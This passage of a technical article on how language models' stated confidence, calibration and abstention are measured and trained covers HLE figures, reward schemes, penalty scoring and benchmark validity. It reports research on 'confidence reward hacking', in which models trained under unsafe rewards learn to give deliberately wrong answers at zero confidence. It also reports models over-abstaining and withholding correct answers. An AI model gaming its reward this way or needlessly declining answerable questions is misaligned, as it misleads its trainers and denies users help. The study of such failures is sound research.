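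ECE also depends on how researchers group the answers. If they put all ten of C's answers into one group, the average confidence is 62% and the accuracy is 60%, so ECE falls from 0.14 to 0.02.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but it also depends on accuracy. When all the answers in a group have the same confidence, and a is the overall accuracy,

Brier score = (RMS calibration error)² + a(1 − a) − Σₘ (nₘ/N) × (accₘ − a)².

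The last term is larger when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is zero for B and 0.24 for C, where it cancels the middle term. A model that is right 95% of the time and always assigns 95% confidence has a Brier score of about 0.05, which is far better than B's, but its confidence is just as useless for finding mistakes.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

When HLE came out in January 2025, Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety reported accuracy and RMS calibration error, on a scale from 0 to 100, for eight models. Every model's calibration error was 73 or higher. The table shows how some later models compare. Its last column adds the two figures to give an upper limit on each model's average confidence, because the RMS error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

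| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| Second place, late 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| First place, late 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |

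The first four rows are from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, and the others are from the Scale Labs leaderboard. Some of the newest models have no calibration figure, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scores 46.12%.

#### Does higher accuracy narrow the gap?

A model's calibration error can fall as its accuracy rises, even if it gets no better at identifying which of its answers are wrong. If a model always assigns 90% confidence to its answers and its accuracy is below 90%, its calibration error is 90 minus its accuracy, so the error falls by one point for every point of accuracy it gains.

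Higher accuracy with unchanged confidence is enough to explain the average improvement in calibration error on the leaderboard. The 22 models that score below 10% have an average accuracy of 6.3% and an average calibration error of 80. The 11 models that score above 30% and have a calibration figure have an average accuracy of 41.2% and an average calibration error of 45. Accuracy is 35 points higher and calibration error 35 points lower, as one would expect if the models were as confident as before but right more often. The true average confidence of the newer models could be a few points lower than this suggests, because the sums in the table are only upper limits.

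Individual models differ a lot, though. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, accuracy rose by 25 points and the error fell by only 21. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, accuracy rose by 23 points and the error fell by 39, so GPT-5 must have been less confident on average than GPT-4o. In late 2026, the model in second place and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have almost the same accuracy, but their errors are 20 and 51 respectively. On the Scale Labs leaderboard of August 2025, one model had an accuracy of 21.64% and an error of 72, while another had 20.32% and 34. Because the models in each pair are about equally accurate, these differences in error must come from the confidence they state. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already noticed, in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, that o3 and o4-mini had much lower errors than their predecessors.

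#### Two distortions in the HLE figures

The launch figures exaggerate how overconfident the models were, because the benchmark excluded questions that leading models could answer. This filter can make even a perfectly calibrated model look badly overconfident. Suppose such a model is 70% confident on each of 1,000 submitted questions and gets 700 right. The filter removes those 700, and on the remaining 300 the model is 70% confident and always wrong, so its calibration error is 70 percentage points. Newer models were not used in the filtering, so some of the improvement since early 2025 may come from comparing them with models that the filter put at a disadvantage. However, newer models probably share many of the older models' mistakes, so the filter may affect their results too.

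Wrong answer keys have a similar effect. If 18% of the keys are wrong, a model that is 90% confident and actually right 90% of the time gets credit for only about 74% of its answers, so it appears overconfident by 16 points. That is a large part of a calibration error of 20 or 39, but a small part of one of 80. Scale Labs points researchers to HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that the Center for AI Safety keeps correcting. Calibration figures for that version would be more informative than those for the original.

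### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

Developers train most reasoning models with reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's stated confidence does not affect this reward, so always stating 100% carries no penalty.

The reward also pushes token probabilities towards the extremes. Suppose a model has two candidate answers to a certain type of question, and the first is right 60% of the time. If the model gives the first answer with probability p, its average reward is

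0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is highest when p is 1. Training therefore rewards the model for giving the first answer every time. Token probabilities and repeated sampling will then both suggest certainty, although the answer is wrong in four cases out of ten. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this concentration on single outputs, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives a similar reason for expecting overconfidence from such training.

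*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The researchers trained it on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers, and measured its confidence over eight attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy improved, but average confidence rose throughout training, even on wrong answers. PCE, a measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

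The change of 0.05 is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence. That year's AIME had only 30 problems, and eight attempts at the same problem are far from independent, so the change could be partly noise. It also may not generalize to other reasoning models, since Han and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were better calibrated than earlier models. OpenAI may have also trained these two for calibration, or the effect may differ between stated percentages and other kinds of confidence.

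#### Rewarding honest confidence

The obvious remedy is to include confidence in the reward. In a method called RLCR, Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q with its answer and subtract a Brier penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 100% confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with 100% confidence earns −1. If the model's true chance of being right is p, its average reward is

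p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being right, p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. When q equals p, the average reward is p², so the model also gains by being right more often.

Other combinations of accuracy and calibration can reward a model for being wrong on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0% is perfectly calibrated. Whether it earns a higher reward than it would for an honest attempt depends on the reward scheme. The table covers five of the schemes they discuss, using a question that an honest attempt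 has a 40% chance of answering correctly.

| Reward | Honest attempt at 40% confidence | Deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.40 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.16 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.08 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.27 | 0 |
| Brier penalty only | −0.24 | 0 |

Under the last three, the model does better by giving up. The logarithmic score adds ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes the logarithmic score's weakness to its unlimited penalty, and credits the Brier score's limited range with preventing the exploit. A limit alone is not enough, because twice the Brier penalty is also limited and still fails. The penalty must also be small enough compared with the reward for a right answer, and Tan and colleagues show that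 for the Brier score the largest safe multiple is one.

They list three conditions for a safe reward. Higher confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one, honesty must give the highest average reward, and this maximum must increase with the chance of being right. They trained language models with safe and unsafe rewards on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of questions about supplied texts. In one of the text sets, they removed two of the sources at random, which made some questions much harder to answer. Models trained with unsafe rewards sometimes learned to fail selectively, while those trained with safe rewards were resistant to this.

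Even safe rewards can penalize a model less for being 20 points too confident than for being 20 points too cautious, or the reverse. The trained models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. By choosing the reward, a developer can therefore influence whether a model's confidence runs high or low, which is another reason not to read a stated percentage as a direct report of what the model can recognize.

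#### Training the probabilities themselves

A reward can also correct token probabilities, without asking for a percentage. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a scheme for questions with fixed options. The model picks option a with probability pₐ and receives the reward cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it isn't. The average training update then follows from a short identity:

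Σₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σₐ (pₐ − cₐ)².

The right-hand side is half the step that would reduce the Brier score most steeply. In the earlier example with two answers, the average reward is 0.6 − p for the first and 0.4 − (1 − p) for the second. Both are zero when p reaches 0.6, so training stops there instead of continuing to 1.

#### The cost in accuracy

In theory, the RLCR reward makes accuracy and calibration compatible. However, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing methods of training calibration improved Qwen3-8B's calibration but lowered its accuracy compared with training on correctness alone.

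One possible reason is that the model learns less from its rare successes on hard problems. Under the formula, an answer with stated confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong, a difference of 2q. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one, compared with a full point more under the correctness-only reward. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some training methods rescale rewards in a way that would partly offset the smaller difference.

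*RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state one confidence for its reasoning and another for its answer, to improve calibration without giving up much accuracy. Separate ratings make sense in principle, because a model can reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. But the correctness reward that the method builds on checks only the final answer, so the training has no independent check on whether the reasoning deserved its rating.

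### Mean confidence on wrong answers

None of the usual summary figures directly shows how confident a model is when it is wrong. The quantity is easy to define. For W wrong answers, it is

mean confidence on wrong answers = (1/W) × Σ cᵢ, summed over the wrong answers only.

The mean confidence on wrong answers needs to be read beside the mean confidence on right answers. A model that assigns 10% confidence to every answer has a mean of only 10% on its wrong answers, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than A's or B's. Model C's confidence is useful because its mean is 90% on right answers and 20% on wrong ones, a difference of 70 points.

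The published HLE figures are nearly enough to calculate a very weak model's mean confidence on wrong answers, because almost all its answers are wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy of 2.7% and calibration error of 89 imply a mean of at least about 75%, and probably closer to 90%.

For stronger models, accuracy and calibration error aren't enough to show whether a model's confidence identifies its mistakes. The top-ranked model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. Those figures would fit a model that assigns 94% confidence to every answer, but they would fit equally well a model that assigns 100% whenever it is right and 58% whenever it is wrong. Only the second model's confidence would distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

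Scale Labs publishes accuracy and calibration error, but not mean confidence on wrong answers or AUROC. It could easily calculate both, since it already has each model's stated confidence and a mark for every answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LLM-Uncertainty-Bench* also has the data needed for these measures, but its page ranks models by accuracy alone. It covers 25 older open-weight models on 49,931 multiple-choice questions, and its data include each model's score for every option, which can be converted into probabilities.

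According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, the Center for AI Safety ranks models on a Risk Index that averages six tests of risky behavior, including miscalibration on HLE. This measure rewards a model for becoming more accurate even if it remains 90% confident in every wrong answer. Mean confidence on wrong answers, shown next to the mean on right ones, would better measure the danger that a user trusts a mistake.

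## Scoring rules that reward knowing when not to answer

A model that reports low confidence in a wrong answer warns the user but still gives it to them. It can avoid this by abstaining. The scoring rule determines whether abstaining helps a model's score, and most tests give no points for it.

### Guessing under plain accuracy

Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. Accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so answering earns on average

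p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

while abstaining always earns 0. Since p can't be negative, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know", and it scores better whenever it has any chance of being right.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

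| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy didn't reflect less knowledge. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, it answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

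### The penalty rule

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering then pays on average when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. So a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. The table shows the average points for answering at three values of p.

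| Threshold t | Penalty | p = 60% | p = 80% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues credit the rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analyzed recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Another version gives 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the first version, so both lead to the same decisions.

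Exams for people have also penalized wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint of the *Nature* paper, lists several Indian entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT. A small penalty sets a low confidence threshold for answering. On a five-option question, losing a quarter of a point for a wrong answer sets the threshold at 20%, which only removes the expected gain from blind guessing.

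### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues also ask why models produce so many false answers in the first place. Their explanation starts with pre-training and holds even if the training text contains no errors.

They compare writing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Half the statements in this task come from the training distribution and are true, and half are random plausible errors. Any base model can do the task if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. With |V| for the number of valid statements, they prove that

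error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is how often the model writes something false, and the misclassification rate is how often it sorts statements wrongly. The last term, δ, compares the probability that the model and the training distribution give to the statements above the cutoff. It is a weak measure of calibration, and pre-training tends to make it small because, when δ is large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

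The bound matters for birthdays. They follow no pattern, so a model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones if the person's birthday wasn't in its training data. In one test, the preprint's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

A second theorem estimates how common such cases are. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that when a fifth of the facts in a sample appear only once, roughly a fifth of the next facts drawn will be new. A model that imitates the text will state dates for people whose birthdays it hasn't seen as readily as the text does, and almost all of those dates will be wrong.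 Almost no country capitals appear only once, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them, and in practice models rarely get them wrong.

The bound approaches 20% only for very large samples. The full formula subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, along with two smaller terms. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8%, and with 100 million it is about 18%. The theorem also doesn't explain why models have often made up references to books and articles, which usually get mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do.

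The bound applies to models that closely imitate their training text, so it doesn't make false answers inevitable in a finished assistant. Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person. Such a model would be badly calibrated in this sense, and the bound would not apply to it.

### What the main benchmarks reward

In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training doesn't eliminate made-up answers partly because developers choose models by their scores on tests that treat abstaining as failure. They examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards, including MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the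 user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so even on WildBench a made-up answer may score higher than an honest refusal.

The survey is good evidence about what the tests reward, but it doesn't measure how strongly the tests influence training. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though the newer model's caution lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, so the company evidently considers more than accuracy.

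Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks rescored, because a separate test of made-up answers would be outweighed by all the others.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Most earlier tests with penalties did not tell the model about them. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which the prompt states the scoring, for example that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large, as students do. Without this information, a cautious model and a bold one may both be behaving sensibly under different assumptions about the scoring.

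They tested a simple safety measure on four models to see how scoring affects the case for using it. The model answers each question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell in the table gives the score without this check, followed by the score with it.

| Model | No penalty, scoring unstated | Penalty of 1, unstated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
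| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check raises every model's score when a wrong answer loses a point, but it lowers every score under plain accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would leave it out.

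It does so whether or not the prompt mentions the penalty, so the penalty alone reverses the incentive. When the penalty was zero, the researchers used a different procedure because the prompt had told the models never to abstain. The model picked the better of its two answers, which unsurprisingly beats a single attempt. The paper still credits the open rubric with making the check worthwhile at every penalty, including zero.

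Stating the penalty helped the models adjust, but not enough. Without the check, GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22 when told the scoring rule. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so always abstaining would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

Open rubrics also make the test less like ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People who ask a chatbot about a drug dose don't include a scoring rule. A model that behaves well only when given one may have learned to follow test instructions without being able to judge for itself how much a mistake would matter.

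### AA-Omniscience

One prominent leaderboard, AA-Omniscience from Artificial Analysis, already penalizes wrong answers. It tests factual recall and launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), and models answer them without search or other tools. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but it doesn't mention a number.

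A model judge sorts the replies into right, partly right, wrong and not attempted. For a question whose answer is 24.8 million heat units per ton of coke, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. Two figures then go beyond accuracy:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The net score is the penalty rule with t = 0.5. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false.

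#### A first place with mostly wrong misses

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrong. That is about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding in the published figures. So when even the top-ranked model doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not, despite a prompt that tells it to abstain when it can't answer.

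It still ranks first because it has so few misses. The same tradeoff appeared in September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) compared two of its predecessors. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43.4 |

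Fable 5.1 answered slightly more questions correctly but also guessed more, and the two effects on its score cancelled out. Fable 5.2's scores come from a newer version of the test, which dropped questions that had become too easy. That change lowers most models' scores, so it can't explain the rise from 43 to 67.

Models with high hallucination rates have led the test since its first weeks. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in late 2025 with a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a rate of 50% for Opus 5 and links it to a greater tendency to answer when unsure. When Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the lead mainly to higher accuracy, which correlates closely with size among open-weight models. The net score therefore largely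 measures how much a model knows.

#### The lowest hallucination rates

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rates in December, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, was next at 8%. The even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September, at 1%, on the older version of the test.

A small model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question, and a program that always abstains has a rate of zero, so a low rate is compatible with knowing almost nothing. The Gemini models are a different case, but they must also be giving up a good deal of accuracy. Fable 5.2 holds the top three places at different settings, the lowest with a net score of 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, a Gemini model would have placed among them at any accuracy above about 66%. On the other hand, a model with that rate answers at most 4% of all questions wrongly,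 a third of Fable 5.2's share.

This is far below Gemini 3 Pro's 88% a year earlier. The questions changed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large drop. Google evidently found a way to make its models abstain while most benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining.

A model that always abstained would earn a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth of 36 models when the test launched. Claude 4.1 Opus led at the time with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues note that no real model came close to always abstaining, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

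### Whether models withhold the right answers

Neither the net score nor the hallucination rate shows how many of a model's abstentions were worthwhile, because nobody finds out what it would have said. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, get around this by asking twice. The model first answers or abstains, and if it abstains, a second prompt makes it give its best guess. They can then compute

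J = P(abstains | its answer is wrong) − P(abstains | its answer is right).

This is the same calculation as hit rate minus false alarm rate for flawed questions, with the model's own errors in place of the flaws. A model that abstains at random scores about zero, however often it abstains.

They used PopQA, a set of factual questions with many obscure subjects. The results for GPT-5 mini show why the second guess matters.

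| Instructions to GPT-5 mini | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 97% | 53.3% | 0.04 |
| Say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 0.35 |
| Confidence, payoffs and principles (I-CALM) | 56% | 35.5% | 0.44 |
| Only the most confident answers kept | 56% | 32.3% | 0.48 |

The plain instruction to admit uncertainty gives the lowest share of wrong answers, but it also suppresses many correct ones. Based on the published rates, about 36% of the answers the model withheld would have been right. The same instruction made Llama 3 8B, an older open-weight model, decline 99.8% of the questions.

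I-CALM is a longer prompt. It asks for a confidence level, lists five principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and states that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4. Under this scoring, answering is better than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 70%. Averaged over three models, I-CALM's J was 28.7% higher than that of the best alternative that answered the same number of questions. For GPT-5 mini, though, ranking the answers by stated confidence and discarding the bottom 44% worked slightly better, so the model's confidence contained at least as much useful information as its decisions about whether to answer.

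### Models that don't act on the penalty

If a model's confidence is useful, we should also check whether the model acts on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, and let them answer or abstain. At a penalty of 100, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 99%. The models should therefore have abstained on nearly every question in HLE, where most of their answers were wrong.

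The models hardly abstained more often at a penalty of 100 than at 0.1, and their stated confidence didn't change much either. GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67%, far below the 91% needed to justify answering at a penalty of 10, yet it kept answering. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

The researchers then decided for the models whether to answer, accepting an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the threshold. This improved all ten scores at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

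They conclude that models' stated confidences contain information about their uncertainty that the models don't use when deciding whether to answer. A model that states 67% and answers anyway is indeed inconsistent, because it disregards either that number or the scoring. Much of the improvement after the correction came from answering less, but all ten scores remained negative, and always abstaining would have earned zero. On these questions, the stated confidences were too high to support good decisions, whoever applied the rule.

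#### One line in the prompt

A model that abstains under a penalty may be reacting to something else. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this with 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. All were given scoring rules worded as in the *Nature* paper. In half the conditions, the prompt also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

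| Threshold stated in the prompt | Abstentions without the line | Abstentions with the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention by about 70 points. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should make a model more cautious, but it didn't change abstention when the line was present and slightly reduced it when the line was absent. An evaluator who saw only the 91% figure might mistake it for a careful response to the stated stakes.

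Abstention was already 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to increase. But four other models in the study abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates changed by at most 3.4 points.

Moon also checked single questions across five thresholds. A model with stable beliefs that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at a higher one. One version of OLMo 3 showed this kind of inconsistency on 40% of the questions. In another test, the prompt included the model's own answer and a stated probability that it was right, and the model had to decide whether to give that answer. The average score was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly.

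Training helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 to decide whether to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then gave it other thresholds. It answered 17% of the questions at 0.3, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. Adding the request "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 93%.

These are small models, and the four much larger ones in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more as the threshold rose. Wang and colleagues' models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, hardly reacted. The *Nature* prompts described a reward for abstaining, while Wang and colleagues' prompts described a penalty for errors. Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining influences models most, which could explain part of the difference, but nobody has run both prompts on the same questions with the strongest models of late 2026. Moon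 recommends that any such test report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions follow the threshold, and which questions it answers.

Applying the threshold outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did, guarantees that raising the threshold never leads to more answers, but the decisions can still be poor. Moon first corrected the models' confidence using questions with known answers. When those questions came from the same datasets as the test, the method clearly beat the models' own decisions at t = 0.5. When they came from a trivia set and the test was PopQA, the method scored worse at t = 0.75 than never answering.

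### No penalty fits every use

The choice of penalty can determine which model ranks first. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. These are four of the models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
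| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |

At a penalty of 1, o1-preview ranks first of the eight models. At a penalty of 2, it drops to fifth and Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first, having given few correct answers but declined 75% of the questions. A model that declined every question would have outscored all eight at both penalties.

A penalty of 1 treats a wrong answer as being as bad as a right one is good. That may suit a trivia quiz, but it is too lenient for questions about drug interactions. Ravikumar therefore proposes publishing scores for a range of thresholds, so that readers can use the one that matches how harmful an error would be for them. One range is enough because any sensible set of rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions is equivalent to some threshold. A model scores higher than it would by never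 answering whenever the threshold is below the share of its attempted answers that are right.

For Claude Fable 5.2, that share is about 79 out of 91, or 87%, excluding partly right answers. Its score on AA-Omniscience would be 43 at a penalty of 3 and −29 at a penalty of 9. These scores assume it would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. A model that adjusts to the stated penalty would do better, so ideally the scores should come from new runs with each penalty in the prompt.

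Penalties also magnify the effect of faulty answer keys. If 18% of the keys are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 82 under plain accuracy, but 64 with a penalty of 1, 28 with a penalty of 3 and −80 with a penalty of 9. Ravikumar therefore treats accurate keys as a precondition, and a version of HLE with penalties would need them more than the current version does.

#### Abstention by type of problem

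In a September 2026 proposal, Ravikumar also asks benchmark makers to score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, publish calibration measures, and break down the abstention rate by type of problem. Two models could each be right on 85% of the questions they attempt, even if one declined 5% of the test and the other 40%. An overall abstention rate would show this difference, but not whether the second model declined the questions it should have.

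Everyone can agree that a model should decline some questions. A model without a clock or a search tool can't know the current time in a particular town, so a test can mark declining as correct. Whether a model should decline a question about an obscure court case depends on what that model knows, which is much harder to establish from outside. Until there is a good method for establishing it, Ravikumar suggests reporting abstention by subject and difficulty.

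The strongest objection, according to Ravikumar, is that developers have already made their models more honest without any reform of benchmarks. Ravikumar answers with an older finding that training for reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, but that figure comes from two pairs of models. The low rates of the Gemini 4 models support the objection but don't prove it, because AA-Omniscience itself penalizes errors and had been part of a widely read index for months. Google may have been responding to the kind of incentive that Ravikumar wants to spread.

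Breaking abstention rates down by language could also show whether rewarding abstention makes a model too cautious in some languages. A model that knows less medicine in Swahili than in English should decline more questions in Swahili, but it might also decline some that it could have answered. Ravikumar recommends comparing languages on equally difficult questions and reporting accuracy on the attempted ones alongside the abstention rate. If the model's Swahili answers are more accurate than its English ones and it still abstains more often in Swahili, it is probably too cautious with Swahili speakers.

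## Whether error detection is a separate ability, and how to test it

Rejecting a false premise, finding the gap in a proof and doubting one's own answer all involve noticing a mistake. They may be a single ability that one score per model could measure, several unrelated skills, or just a reflection of how good a model is in general. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s with tests of traits such as personality, and AI researchers have started to borrow their methods.

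### Convergent and discriminant validity

Tests of the same ability should rank models in a similar order (convergent validity), and their rankings should agree less with those from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A model that does well on one should do well on the other. But if MATH scores predict FrontierMath scores no better than they predict scores on a geography quiz, there is little reason to say that either benchmark measures mathematics in particular.

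If error detection is a separate ability, scores on ill-posed questions should correlate with scores on flawed arguments, and both should correlate less with problem-solving scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well on BullshitBench's nonsense questions but poorly on the ill-posed mathematics in Soohak, which is one sign that scores on different error-detection tests may not correlate.

Tests can show discriminant validity even when their scores correlate. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers need a theory of how abilities relate before they can judge whether the correlations are as expected. It holds, for example, that reasoning and social intelligence should be uncorrelated. Error detection is more closely related to reasoning than social intelligence is, because a model that can't do the algebra in an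 argument won't find a contradiction in it. A sensible theory would therefore predict that error detection correlates positively with problem solving, but less strongly than two tests of problem solving correlate with each other.

### How often benchmark makers check

Few benchmark makers do this kind of analysis. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for benchmarks of language models. A language model screened the 2,189 matches and kept 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 benchmarks and answered a set of questions about each.

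| Fault | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No statistical test or estimate of uncertainty | 84.0% |
| No comparison with a human baseline | 67.6% |
| No comparison with benchmarks of similar abilities | 64.8% |
| No evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 46.6% |
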